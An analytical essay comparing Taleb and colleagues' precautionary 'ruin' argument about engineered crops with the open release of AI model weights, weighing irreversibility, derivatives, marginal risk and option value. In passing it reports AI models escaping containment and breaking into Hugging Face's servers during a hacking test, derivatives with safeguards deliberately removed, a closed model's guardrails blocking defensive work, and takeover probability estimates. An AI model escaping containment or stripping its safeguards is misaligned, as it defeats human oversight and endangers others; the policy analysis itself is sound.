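# Open-weight AI models and engineered crops: does spread beyond recall make open release a systemic risk?

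## The ruin test for engineered crops, and what an open-weight model is

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. Its maker publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, and other people copy the file, alter it and publish their own versions. Nobody can recall all the copies. People who work on AI governance disagree about how much this matters. Part of the disagreement is about whether harm from an open release can spread through a whole connected system, while harm from a product that its maker can switch off would stay limited.

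Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argued that genetically engineered crops belong under a strict precautionary principle, partly because their genes spread and nobody can recall them. The five authors, whose affiliations were in engineering, philosophy, mathematics and complex systems, relied more on probability theory than on plant biology. They did not discuss AI, so every step from their argument to model weights is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to them.

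### Ruin, and why repetition matters

Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Taleb and colleagues quote, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and colleagues want a much stricter rule that applies much less often, only to actions whose harm could be systemic and could end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. Where the rule applies, it overrides every other consideration. Everywhere else they recommend ordinary risk management, in which decision-makers weigh gains and losses by their probabilities.

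Ruin is a term from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses his last coin cannot keep betting, however good the next bet would have been. Probability theorists call such a state an absorbing barrier, which a process can enter but cannot leave. A loss counts as ruin only if it is irreversible, so a system that loses nine tenths of its value but can rebuild has suffered a disaster short of ruin.

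Small chances of ruin accumulate. Suppose that each exposure to some danger carries a probability *p* of ruin. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of meeting ruin somewhere along the way is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Taleb and colleagues mention a risk of one in ten thousand but don't calculate how it adds up over repeated exposures. With *p* = 1/10,000, a thousand exposures give roughly a 10% chance of ruin, ten thousand give about 63%, and fifty thousand give over 99%. Because the risk accumulates in this way, they object to the defence that somebody is taking a small risk just once, which could equally be used to justify the next risk.

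The sum assumes that the exposures are independent and that *p* stays constant, and real cases can violate both assumptions. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the probability of ruin at the next, the total probability would stay below 2 in 10,000, however many exposures followed. If a single hidden fact made either all the exposures safe or all of them fatal, ten thousand exposures would be no more dangerous than one. For AI models, it probably makes sense to count each release as one exposure, since ten thousand copies of the same weights share their faults and are far from independent.

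The same arithmetic limits what we can infer from a clean record. If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, a thousand exposures will pass without ruin about nine times in ten, so surviving them is only weak evidence that the danger was absent. It would be strong evidence against a risk of one in a hundred. Taleb and colleagues call inferring safety from a short run of survival the Russian roulette fallacy.

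Taleb and colleagues also set ruin apart from other losses because they measure harm by the destruction summed over the time it lasts. If the destruction lasts forever, the harm is infinite. It remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Alone, this reasoning would rule out almost every action, since almost every action has some conceivable path to catastrophe. They avoid that result by treating some classes of risk as having practically zero probability, arguing that the Earth has come through trillions of natural variations. Their argument then depends on how one separates the risks that count from those that do not.

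### Local or systemic, thin or fat

Local harm stays bounded, while systemic harm can spread through a whole connected system. A pedestrian's fatal misjudgment of traffic doesn't kill pedestrians in other cities, but a failed bank's unpaid debts can bring down its creditors. Taleb and colleagues argue that analysts can tell these cases apart by looking at how a system is connected, without knowing which harm will occur. When Trevor Charles, a biologist who reviewed the paper, asked for an example, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, pointed to research on financial networks, cascading blackouts in power grids, and epidemics. They wrote that the mechanisms differ, but that in each case harm passes between connected parts until it meets a boundary.

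"Systemic" has other meanings in writing about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes labour-market effects and risks to human autonomy as systemic risks. An open-weight model could add to either without starting anything that propagates in the 2014 sense.

Taleb and colleagues also sort risks by how losses are distributed. Body weight has thin tails because no one person can dominate the total weight of a crowd, whereas wealth has fat tails because a single individual can own more than the poorest two billion people together. Their formal definition of fat tails uses the subexponential class of distributions. If Sₙ is the sum of *n* independent losses and Mₙ is the largest of them, the ratio P(Sₙ > *x*) / P(Mₙ > *x*) approaches 1 as *x* grows. This means that when the total loss is enormous, one event is almost always responsible for it.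 Past averages are a poor guide to such risks because the event that matters may not have happened yet.

Connections between the parts of a system tend to give its outcomes fatter tails, meaning that extreme events become more likely. Many small, independent shocks largely cancel out, and by the central limit theorem their aggregate stays close to its average. This no longer holds when one shock sets off the next. Taleb and colleagues cite the financial crash of 2008, which followed a period of data so calm that economists had named it the Great Moderation.

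Crossing the two distinctions gives them a table with four cells.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Domain of the precautionary principle |

The precautionary principle applies only to the bottom right cell. Taleb and colleagues exclude small-scale nuclear power because a meltdown or leak can do great harm but stays far below global scale, and because researchers have studied the harm closely enough to weigh the risks against the benefits. They would apply the principle if nuclear power grew so large that its dangers were no longer local.

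Inside that cell, whoever proposes a practice has to show with near-certainty that it is harmless, because evidence of ruin arrives too late to use. Ordinarily the burden of proof is on whoever wants to stop the practice, who has to produce evidence of harm. Charles objected that nobody had ever reported adverse health effects linked to genetic modification. Taleb and colleagues disputed the claim, but argued that it didn't matter because the principle does not need evidence of harm.

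Under this scheme, critics of a technology still have to show that the exposure is systemic and that the tails are fat. For crops, Taleb and colleagues infer both from the structure of the situation, and they told Charles that they had performed no statistical analysis. A reader can therefore accept all of the mathematics and still reject the verdict on crops by disputing which cell crops belong in.

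### Two routes from a crop to a systemic harm

The verdict covers only some of what breeders do. On their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues say that by GMOs they mean transgenics, the products of gene transfer, which they put in a different risk class from conventional breeding. The reply to Charles uses a slightly wider definition that includes any organism whose genes somebody has modified in a targeted way.

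The 2014 paper groups the risks of these crops by what they threaten (ecosystems and human health) and by what contributes to them (genetic engineering and monoculture). For a comparison with software, grouping them by how the harm would get everywhere is more useful. The two routes are ecological spread and the ubiquity of the crops themselves.

The ecological route begins with gene flow, the movement of genes from one plant population to another by pollen or seed. When pollen from a crop fertilises a wild relative, the hybrid seed gets half of its genes from each parent. If the hybrid is fertile and crosses with wild plants, its offspring carry on average a quarter of the crop's genes, the next generation an eighth, and after five such crosses less than 2%. But a plant inherits the engineered gene whole or not at all, so the gene can persist in some descendants even as the crop's other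 genes dwindle. Geneticists call it introgression when repeated crossing lastingly incorporates a gene into another population. How far introgression goes depends a good deal on fitness, the number of surviving offspring that plants with the gene leave relative to plants without it.

Taleb and colleagues hold that once engineered plants have crossed with wild ones, nobody can separate them, so the effects are irreversible across the system. When Charles asked for a citation on uncontrolled spread, they named a 2013 atlas of escaped engineered plants and added that connectivity was their main concern. The Parrott Lab, a crop laboratory at the University of Georgia, objects that the argument leaves out biological constraints.

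The route through ubiquity requires no gene flow. Even if an engineered maize plant never crossed with any other plant, a hidden defect in it could cause harm everywhere at once if most farmers grew it and nearly everyone ate it. Taleb and colleagues report that engineered varieties made up almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans in the United States in 2014, and note that people eat corn as syrup, oil, starch and meal as well as on the cob. The agricultural half of this route is monoculture, which means relying on one variety so widely that a single defect affects the whole crop. They illustrate it with the nineteenth-century potato famine, in which the failed crop was not engineered.

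Charles pointed out that farmers practise monoculture with or without genetic engineering. Taleb and colleagues agreed that the two are distinct and that monoculture in conventionally bred crops is itself a systemic concern. They argued that engineering makes it worse because an engineered plant has not come through a long history of selection in any ecosystem. Breeders make small changes, and the bad ones die out locally, whereas engineers move genes between distant species and farmers plant the results over whole regions within a few years.

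The argument about crops relies heavily on that contrast between tinkering from below and engineering from above, but the contrast fits software badly. One firm designs and trains a base model, which looks like engineering from above, but strangers then make many small modifications to it, which looks more like the tinkering that Taleb and colleagues favour. They name the internet, Wikipedia and communities of iPhone app developers as successes of the evolutionary approach, so a defender of open release could also quote the 2014 paper.

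The two routes also differ in what cannot be undone. On the ecological route it is the spread of the gene, which may stay in wild populations after farmers stop planting the crop. On the route through ubiquity it is people's exposure, since farmers and shops could withdraw the product, but only after nearly everyone had eaten it. Taleb and colleagues write that systemic risks would mean "a recall happening too late", after listing drug recalls, including thalidomide and Vioxx, most of which they class as local harms. Something that is impossible to recall may therefore do no damage, while an easily recalled product may do its damage before the recall. The word "irreversible" covers both an impossible recall and harm done before a recall, so anyone arguing about open weights has to specify which they mean.

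### Weights, derivatives and family trees

A language model is a long list of numbers and a fixed recipe for combining them with the user's input. Training sets these numbers, called weights, which CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* defines as the parameters that determine how a model behaves. For practical purposes, anyone with the weights and enough computing power has the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls a model open-weight when the public can download its parameters. Most models that people call open source are only open-weight, because their makers keep back the training data and training code. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its servers, and customers send requests through an interface.

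Anyone who has the weights can make a derivative, a new model built from the old one (the base model). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights somewhat and can make a general model a better legal assistant, for example. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In LoRA, the common version, a table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A, at width 8, hold about 65,000 in total. The adapter file is therefore small, but it works only with a copy of the base model. Adapters are the most common derivatives of recent generative models such as Llama 3, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

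The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and lets the model run on cheaper machines, often with some loss of accuracy. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. The simplest method averages the weights position by position, which works only if the models have the same shape.

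Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. This transfers behaviour without copying or needing access to the weights, so a rival can distil a closed model by putting enough questions to it through its public interface.

A family tree records which models were derived from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the descendants of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. The base model had eighteen direct descendants, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had recorded descendants of their own, and one had far more than the other. The whole tree contained 147 models over five generations, and other trees are much larger.

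Laufer and colleagues compare fine-tuning to asexual reproduction, in which each child has one parent, and merging to sexual reproduction, in which it has two or more. A merge joins branches, so a family that contains merges is technically a network rather than a tree. Merging is the closest software equivalent to a crop crossing with a wild relative. The record of these links is incomplete because it relies on what developers document. It covers fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and merges, but a distilled model need not show any link to its source model, and developers can leave the base model field blank.

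As Tse and colleagues observe, a firm can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot close an open one afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise treats released models as beyond recall. Recall here means removing something from everywhere it has spread, so taking down the original download page is not enough. Open release also makes faults harder to repair. The host of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, while corrected open weights help only the people who choose to install them.

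### Four links that the comparison needs

The crop argument carries over to open weights only if four claims all hold. The chain of claims is a reconstruction of what Taleb and colleagues' ecological argument requires, worded generally enough to fit software. They do not set the claims out as a chain themselves.

1. The released thing spreads beyond the control of whoever released it. Wind and insects carry pollen whether or not anybody wants them to. Weights move when a person, or a program that a person set running, copies them, so their spread follows demand and people can influence it by influencing one another.

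2. Nobody can undo the spread. For a crop this means that the gene persists after planting stops, in wild relatives or in feral populations, which are crop plants that live and reproduce outside cultivation. For a model it means that copies or derivatives survive after the maker withdraws the original. A forgotten file on a disk counts as survival in a weaker sense than a model that people still use.

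3. Harm travels with the thing that spreads. This link is easy to skip, because persistence already sounds bad. Yet a gene can sit in a wild population for decades and do nothing of note, and a derivative may or may not inherit the property that made its base model dangerous. The harm also has to propagate. A thousand people who each misuse the same file in unconnected ways cause a thousand local harms, which may be terrible in total and still not be systemic.

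4. The harm can reach ruin, a loss from which the system concerned cannot recover. Anyone who asserts this has to name the system. A local population of wild plants, a national food supply and the human species can all meet ruin, and the 2014 argument for precaution at any price concerns harm on the largest scale.

If any one of these links fails, so does the ecological analogy. The route through ubiquity is less demanding, because wide use takes the place of the first two links. Tse and colleagues describe the open-weight version, in which a large share of applications rely on a few base models and one unresolved flaw causes failures in many places at once. But a closed model that most firms rent from a single supplier could fit the same description, even if no copy ever left the supplier's servers.

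## Three answers to whether open release is a systemic risk

People who argue about open release rarely cite the 2014 test, and most use the word "systemic" loosely, but their arguments still suggest three answers to its question. Some imply that open release is dangerous in itself because nobody can reverse it. Many companies and commentators argue that irreversibility matters less than how much danger a release adds to what already exists, and that openness also helps defenders. Others would release some models openly and hold back the rest, depending on what each model can do.

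### Yes, because nobody can take a release back

*Beyond the Binary*, by Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, argues from irreversibility. It says that open-weight models come with "no undo button" and pose systemic risks that neither regulation nor technical safeguards can contain. It proposes tiered release rather than an end to open release, so its answer is "it depends". It is hard to find anyone who defends a plain yes, but the premises of *Beyond the Binary* are a good place to look for the best case for one.

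A developer who publishes weights makes an irreversible decision on everyone's behalf. CFG's researchers point out that there is no shared standard for when to hold back, so one firm's caution doesn't bind another. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already published the weights of R1, whose updated version scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate capability benchmarks that July. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge that those benchmarks don't correspond directly to Anthropic's risk measures.

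The risk of a dangerous release also grows with the number of developers deciding separately, even if each is cautious. If ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently had a 90% chance of deciding against it, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The other nine could press the tenth to withdraw a recallable product, but published weights can't be recalled, so the most optimistic developer effectively decides for all ten.

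Later techniques can also draw new abilities out of old weights. Tests at release measure only what people know how to get out of a model at the time. Meta published the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, shortly before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, which worked through problems at length before answering. By February 2025, researchers had released about a thousand worked examples that were enough to teach an ordinary open model to do the same. Anyone who had kept the Llama weights could then try to give the model an ability that no tester would have known to look for at release.

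This complicates the earlier arithmetic of ruin, which counted each release as one exposure. If a new technique can make old weights more dangerous, then each such technique is a further exposure, and it covers every capable model that anyone has ever published. The count would keep rising even if all developers stopped releasing weights tomorrow. (This step is a reconstruction, and the CFG researchers do not take it.)

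Errors discovered after release are a further problem, and some may not be in the file the developer published. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data, a change that standard evaluations often didn't detect. Legal terms don't solve the problem either. Meta's licence for its open models forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

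Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also don't count the lack of observed catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far as evidence of safety. Taleb and colleagues make a similar point about Russian roulette, but a gambler who survives one pull of the trigger faces the same gun at the next, while developers keep releasing more capable models. The record so far therefore covers weaker models than the ones people are worried about.

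Legislators have come closest to reversing the burden of proof. According to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers that opposes such rules, members of Congress from both parties have repeatedly proposed allowing open release of frontier models, the most capable of the day, only if a licensing authority considers them low-risk. Some versions would make it a crime even to download an unlicensed model.

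This supports the first two steps of the crop argument but gives little support to the other two, which concern harm and ruin. Some models plainly have no ability whose misuse could spread and do permanent damage. That is probably why the people who argue best from irreversibility advocate tiers.

### No, because what counts is the danger a release adds

In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distilling American models. The industry responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia,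 Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 on 2 August. The list later passed 270, and by then OpenAI and Google had signed but Anthropic had not.

The signatories grant that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they deny that this justifies prohibition. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas many independent teams can examine an open model and repair the flaws they find. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This directly contradicts Taleb and colleagues, since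 the 2014 rule is meant for cases in which it is too late to act once harm has been demonstrated.

The letter relies on the idea of marginal risk, which is the danger with the release minus the danger without it. If an attacker can already get nine tenths of the help he needs from textbooks and existing models, only the remaining tenth counts toward the new release's marginal risk. Marginal risk can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

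The AI Frontiers essay applies this idea most directly. It argued in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that there was little evidence of open models raising catastrophic risk above the existing baseline. Its reason was that a developer's safeguards are one layer among several. Banks block suspicious payments, platforms take down content, and sellers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA control who gets the ingredients of weapons. This judgement was about the models of 2025, and anyone who relies on it has to reassess it for each new generation.

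OpenAI reasoned in a similar way before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. According to CFG's researchers, the company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. The researchers object that this baseline rises as more dangerous models are released. Suppose that each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the last. No single increase looks substantial, but after twenty releases the danger is about 2.65 times what it was at the start. A developer could avoid this by measuring against a fixed date in the past, but it would then be holding back its own model because of danger that other firms' releases had already created. Neither baseline is obviously right, so a regulator who cares about the total danger should probably look at both.

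The AI Frontiers article and Taleb and colleagues disagree more deeply about uncertainty. The article argues that risk depends on the probability of a harm, its size, and how confident we are in both estimates, so low confidence weakens the case for restriction. Taleb and colleagues argue that low confidence strengthens it, because being less sure about a system means allowing for a wider spread of outcomes, which puts more probability beyond the point of ruin. For example, if losses follow a bell curve and ruin lies five standard deviations from the average, its probability is about 3 in 10 million. If the true standard deviation is one and a half times the estimate, the probability is about 4 in 10,000, over a thousand times higher. With fat tails, the probability of ruin is larger even if the estimated standard deviation is right.

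Caution seems reasonable if there is a point of no return and no one knows how close it is. If losses are bounded and errors are possible in both directions, it seems reasonable to give speculative fears less weight than measured benefits. The argument about uncertainty therefore can't be settled without knowing whether the fourth link holds, which is what the two sides originally disagreed about.

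An incident from the same month as the letter supports the claim about defence. During a hacking test, several of OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial closed model, but the model's safety guardrails blocked the work, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also cites the episode, though it wrongly names Anthropic's Claude as the attacker. The incident shows that guardrails can obstruct a defender who is responding to an attack. One incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, and Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, also signed the letter.

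The rest of the case concerns power. The AI Frontiers article warns of a "digital feudalism" in which everybody rents AI from a few firms, and Cato's commentary treats government restriction as a bigger threat to innovation and liberty than open models are to security. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that domestic penalties on open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. The AI Frontiers article concedes that if progress depends on ever larger training runs, only a few rich firms will be able to build frontier models, and those firms may stop releasing them openly.

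### Tinkering from below, with a base built from above

Defenders of open weights could quote the 2014 paper's preference for tinkering, which extends beyond crops. In a list of the features of two kinds of risk, Taleb and colleagues put "bottom-up, tinkering" under ordinary risk management and "top-down engineered" under precaution. They describe an effort to modernise air traffic control by conventional engineering, which cost between $3 billion and $6 billion. Its managers could not evaluate the risks, so they gave up without changing any part of the system. Taleb and colleagues believe that progress has come from tinkering in which mistakes stay bounded.

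Open derivatives look rather like that. By August 2025, according to the AI Frontiers essay, developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. The essay adds that people who work in a field know best what a model needs to do there. A closed model, by contrast, changes for every customer whenever its host updates it, so a bad update can reach them all on the same day. On this reading, the 2014 paper supports open weights over central hosting.

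The obvious reply is that all this tinkering starts from a base that one firm engineered. A farmer who crosses an engineered tomato with local varieties is doing traditional breeding, but the inserted gene did not come from that process, and crossing does not exempt it from the 2014 argument. A flaw in a base model can likewise persist in thousands of derivatives whose makers never changed that part of its behaviour.

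Selection also works differently for models than for crops. A bad crop variety fails where it grows, but a model derivative that helps its user commit fraud harms somebody else, and it will spread if enough users like it. CFG's researchers note that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Those versions are products of tinkering too. Taleb and colleagues also argue that selection works only if new variations arrive slowly enough. Probably nobody could learn in time which of 160,000 derivatives were mistakes.

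This reply has limits, though, because the closed version of a model comes from the same top-down engineering, and outsiders can't tinker with its weights at all. The tinkering argument therefore gives some support to open release over closed release of an equally capable model. It does not count against the view that the model should not be in general use in either form.

Both sides of the debate over regulation can also cite the 2014 paper. It warns against preventing harm by adding interventions, because their side effects may create new dangers, and recommends removing the source of the threat instead. An opponent of licensing can cite the warning, and a critic of open release can answer that not publishing a file adds nothing to the system.

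### It depends on what the model can do

In *Beyond the Binary*, the CFG researchers Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say they think "open-weight model" is too broad a category to have a single level of risk. In mid-2025, some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others. The researchers would let developers keep publishing most models, and they see no general need to withdraw existing ones. For a frontier model above some danger threshold, a developer would give the weights only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The researchers accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They leave the choice of thresholds to government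 AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

Anthropic published a response to the letter by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July 2026. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he said open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because their makers can't withdraw them and find it very difficult to apply guardrails or monitor use. He thinks governments should require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, and that the results should show whether openness makes a given model more dangerous.

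Amodei thinks the bans under discussion in Washington would not address the main dangers. They would forbid American businesses to use Chinese open models, but terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the bans would not affect them. His main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression, has little to do with open weights, because the most dangerous model of that kind might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to an army.

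He also disputes the signatories' confidence that wide access favours defenders. A capable model might let somebody quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. Giving both sides the same model would then do little to help the defender. Amodei wants pre-release testing to settle such questions. Testing can measure a model's abilities, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on vaccine factories, hospitals and DNA suppliers, and testing a model reveals little about those. He admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part.

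Anthropic has money at stake because it sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones compete with them. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of lobbying to hamstring its Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied. In the same response, Amodei also calls for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. *Cui Bono*, a blog post on the commercial interests of both sides, observes that these measures protect the investment needed to train frontier models.

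The letter's signatories also stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, cloud companies rent out those chips, and startups want something cheaper than the leading closed models. Palantir, another signatory, had just expanded a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for American government agencies. The Microsoft letter also asks policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft, which would help firms that distil. These interests are a reason to prefer arguments that outsiders can check over assurances from any of the companies, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

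*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* attempts to weigh the harms of open release against its benefits, which CFG and Amodei leave to future testers. It estimates that releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause roughly 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people by the essay's figure. At that toll, 100,000 expected deaths correspond to an added chance of about one in 300 each year. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the author doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are worth that much.

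The author nevertheless thinks that such releases would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers could use the weights to study how to control far more powerful AI systems, and the public would see sooner what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a slight reduction would matter a great deal. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, lowering its probability by one in 80,000 would save 100,000 lives in expectation.

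Nobody can measure an effect that small, and it could equally have the opposite sign, since open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable. The author acknowledges this drawback but judges the net effect to be good. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, developers could get most of the benefit without releasing the dangerous models.

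The author thinks releasing weights probably becomes harmful once models can make algorithmic progress in AI about 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Even before models reach that point, the author would not campaign for release, but also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it.

Taleb and colleagues would reject this reasoning if the danger were systemic, because their rule forbids accepting a chance of ruin in exchange for benefits. They compared a similar argument about crops, that people would starve without genetic engineering, to urging the poor to play Russian roulette. The comparison fits AI less well, because humanity can recover from even a horrific famine, whereas a takeover that killed everyone would be ruin by any definition. If releasing and withholding both carry some chance of ruin, a rule against risking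 ruin gives no way to choose between them, and one has to compare probabilities.

### What waiting is worth

Delayed release can also be justified without assuming infinite losses. Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, analysed irreversible projects, such as building on wild land. They showed that a positive expected return is not enough to justify starting such a project now if the planner can learn something by waiting. A planner who waits to drain a marsh can still preserve it if it turns out to be valuable. Economists call the value of keeping that choice "option value".

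Suppose an open release yields benefits of 10 a year for two years, with a 10% chance of causing a loss L. The expected value of releasing now is 20 − 0.1L. The developer could instead withhold the weights for a year and learn whether the danger is real. There is a 90% chance that it isn't, in which case the developer releases the model and gains 10 in the remaining year. Otherwise it keeps the weights and gains nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 9, which is more than 20 − 0.1L when L exceeds 110.

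| Loss L | Release now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 9 | Release now |
| 110 | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 150 | 5 | 9 | Wait |
| 250 | −5 | 9 | Wait |

A developer who only compared releasing now with never releasing would release whenever L was below 200. Between 110 and 200, immediate release has a positive expected value but is still the wrong choice, because it is irreversible. If the developer could recall the model after a year, before the loss occurred, immediate release would yield 10 in the first year and an expected 9 in the second. That total of 19 is more than the expected 9 from waiting, however large L is.

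The example assumes that a year's wait reveals whether the model is dangerous. Suppose instead that a year of testing catches a dangerous model with probability *q* and never flags a safe one. If the developer releases after a clean result, waiting is worth 9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)(10 − L). Waiting compares best with the alternatives at L = 200, where releasing now and never releasing are both worth nothing. Even there, it is the best choice only if *q* is above 10/19, or about 53%. If the tests catch half of the dangerous models, the developer should therefore either publish at once or not at all, whatever the value of L.

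The benefit of waiting also depends on what other developers do. If there is an even chance that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model during the year, waiting prevents the loss only half the time, and the threshold for L doubles from 110 to 220. This is the same problem as in the case of the ten developers, and it explains why Amodei's testing requirement needs China's participation.

People may also learn more from a release than from a delay, as the signatories' argument about outside scrutiny implies. A developer can get some of that knowledge by offering the model through an interface before publishing the weights. Firms already do something similar when they keep their open models weaker than their closed ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the closed GPT-5, and approved it partly because it was the weaker model. The AI Frontiers author objects to this practice because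 it would leave everyone dependent on a few firms for the best models. This objection implies that each year of delay does more harm than it appears to.

The option-value argument is weaker than the ruin argument. It treats the possible loss as finite, weighs benefits against it, and recommends delay only while people are learning something from it. The developer may publish after a good test gives a clean result, whereas under the 2014 rule, the developer of a model in the precautionary cell would still have to show with near-certainty that the model is harmless. A defender of the first answer can reply that a year of testing won't reveal what later techniques will draw out of the weights. That is a fair objection to any fixed waiting period, but applied consistently, it would forbid ever publishing a capable model, since there will always be later techniques.

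### Five points of disagreement

The CFG researchers, Amodei and the letter's signatories all accept that developers cannot control a model's weights after releasing them. But they disagree, explicitly or by implication, on five points.

1. How long a released model persists in use. The argument from irreversibility needs old copies and their derivatives to remain capable and in circulation, and a file that nobody runs contributes little to it.

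2. What derivatives inherit. If a dangerous ability passes down a family tree while the safeguards drop out, tinkering multiplies the danger. If tinkerers remove faults as they go, it reduces it.

3. Whether harm spreads along with the copies. The first answer needs harm that propagates and could end in ruin. On the second, misuse mostly adds local harms to a baseline that is already there, and on the third, the answer changes as models become more capable.

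4. Whether closed models are any safer. The signatories regard a few closed models as single points of failure, while Amodei stresses that a host can monitor a closed model and apply guardrails to it.

5. Whether anything can contain the danger, before release or after it. Tiered release depends on tests and technical safeguards that work, and the AI Frontiers author relies on banks, platforms and DNA suppliers to stop what the developer did not.

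## What engineered genes did after they left the field

Farmers have grown engineered crops commercially since the mid-1990s, which provides three decades of evidence on persistence, the first of these disagreements. Engineered genes are also unusually easy to track, because a test strip can detect the protein they produce in a leaf sample. If the 2014 ecological argument fits the crops that farmers planted, some engineered genes should have spread, persisted after planting stopped, and caused harm. A few did spread and persist. The harm has been modest so far, and the genes that persisted were not in maize or soybeans, the two crops whose dominance in American fields Taleb and colleagues cite.

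### Fourteen cases of escape

In 2005 Marvier and Van Acker called the movement of engineered genes beyond their intended destinations "a virtual certainty". In *"Born to Run"?* (2018), Norman Ellstrand, a plant biologist at the University of California, Riverside, checked that prediction against the reports that had accumulated since. He looked for engineered genes in free-living plants, which grow without anyone tending them, and counted a find only if a test of the plant's DNA or proteins supported it. He grouped the finds into 14 cases by species, legal status and type of occurrence. Together the cases cover more than a thousand populations.

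Some of the escapes were brief. In 2002 and 2004, inspectors in Nebraska and Iowa found maize engineered to produce industrial compounds, including drugs, growing in soybean and sorghum fields. It had sprouted from seed left in the soil by the previous year's trials, and was eradicated. Small numbers of engineered maize plants appeared near grain ports in South Korea, which doesn't allow farmers to grow them. Between 2013 and 2016, unapproved engineered wheat turned up in single fields in Oregon, Montana and Washington. Each field had a different engineered line, and nobody knows how the wheat got there. One of the 14 cases is a single hybrid plant on a Vancouver roadside.

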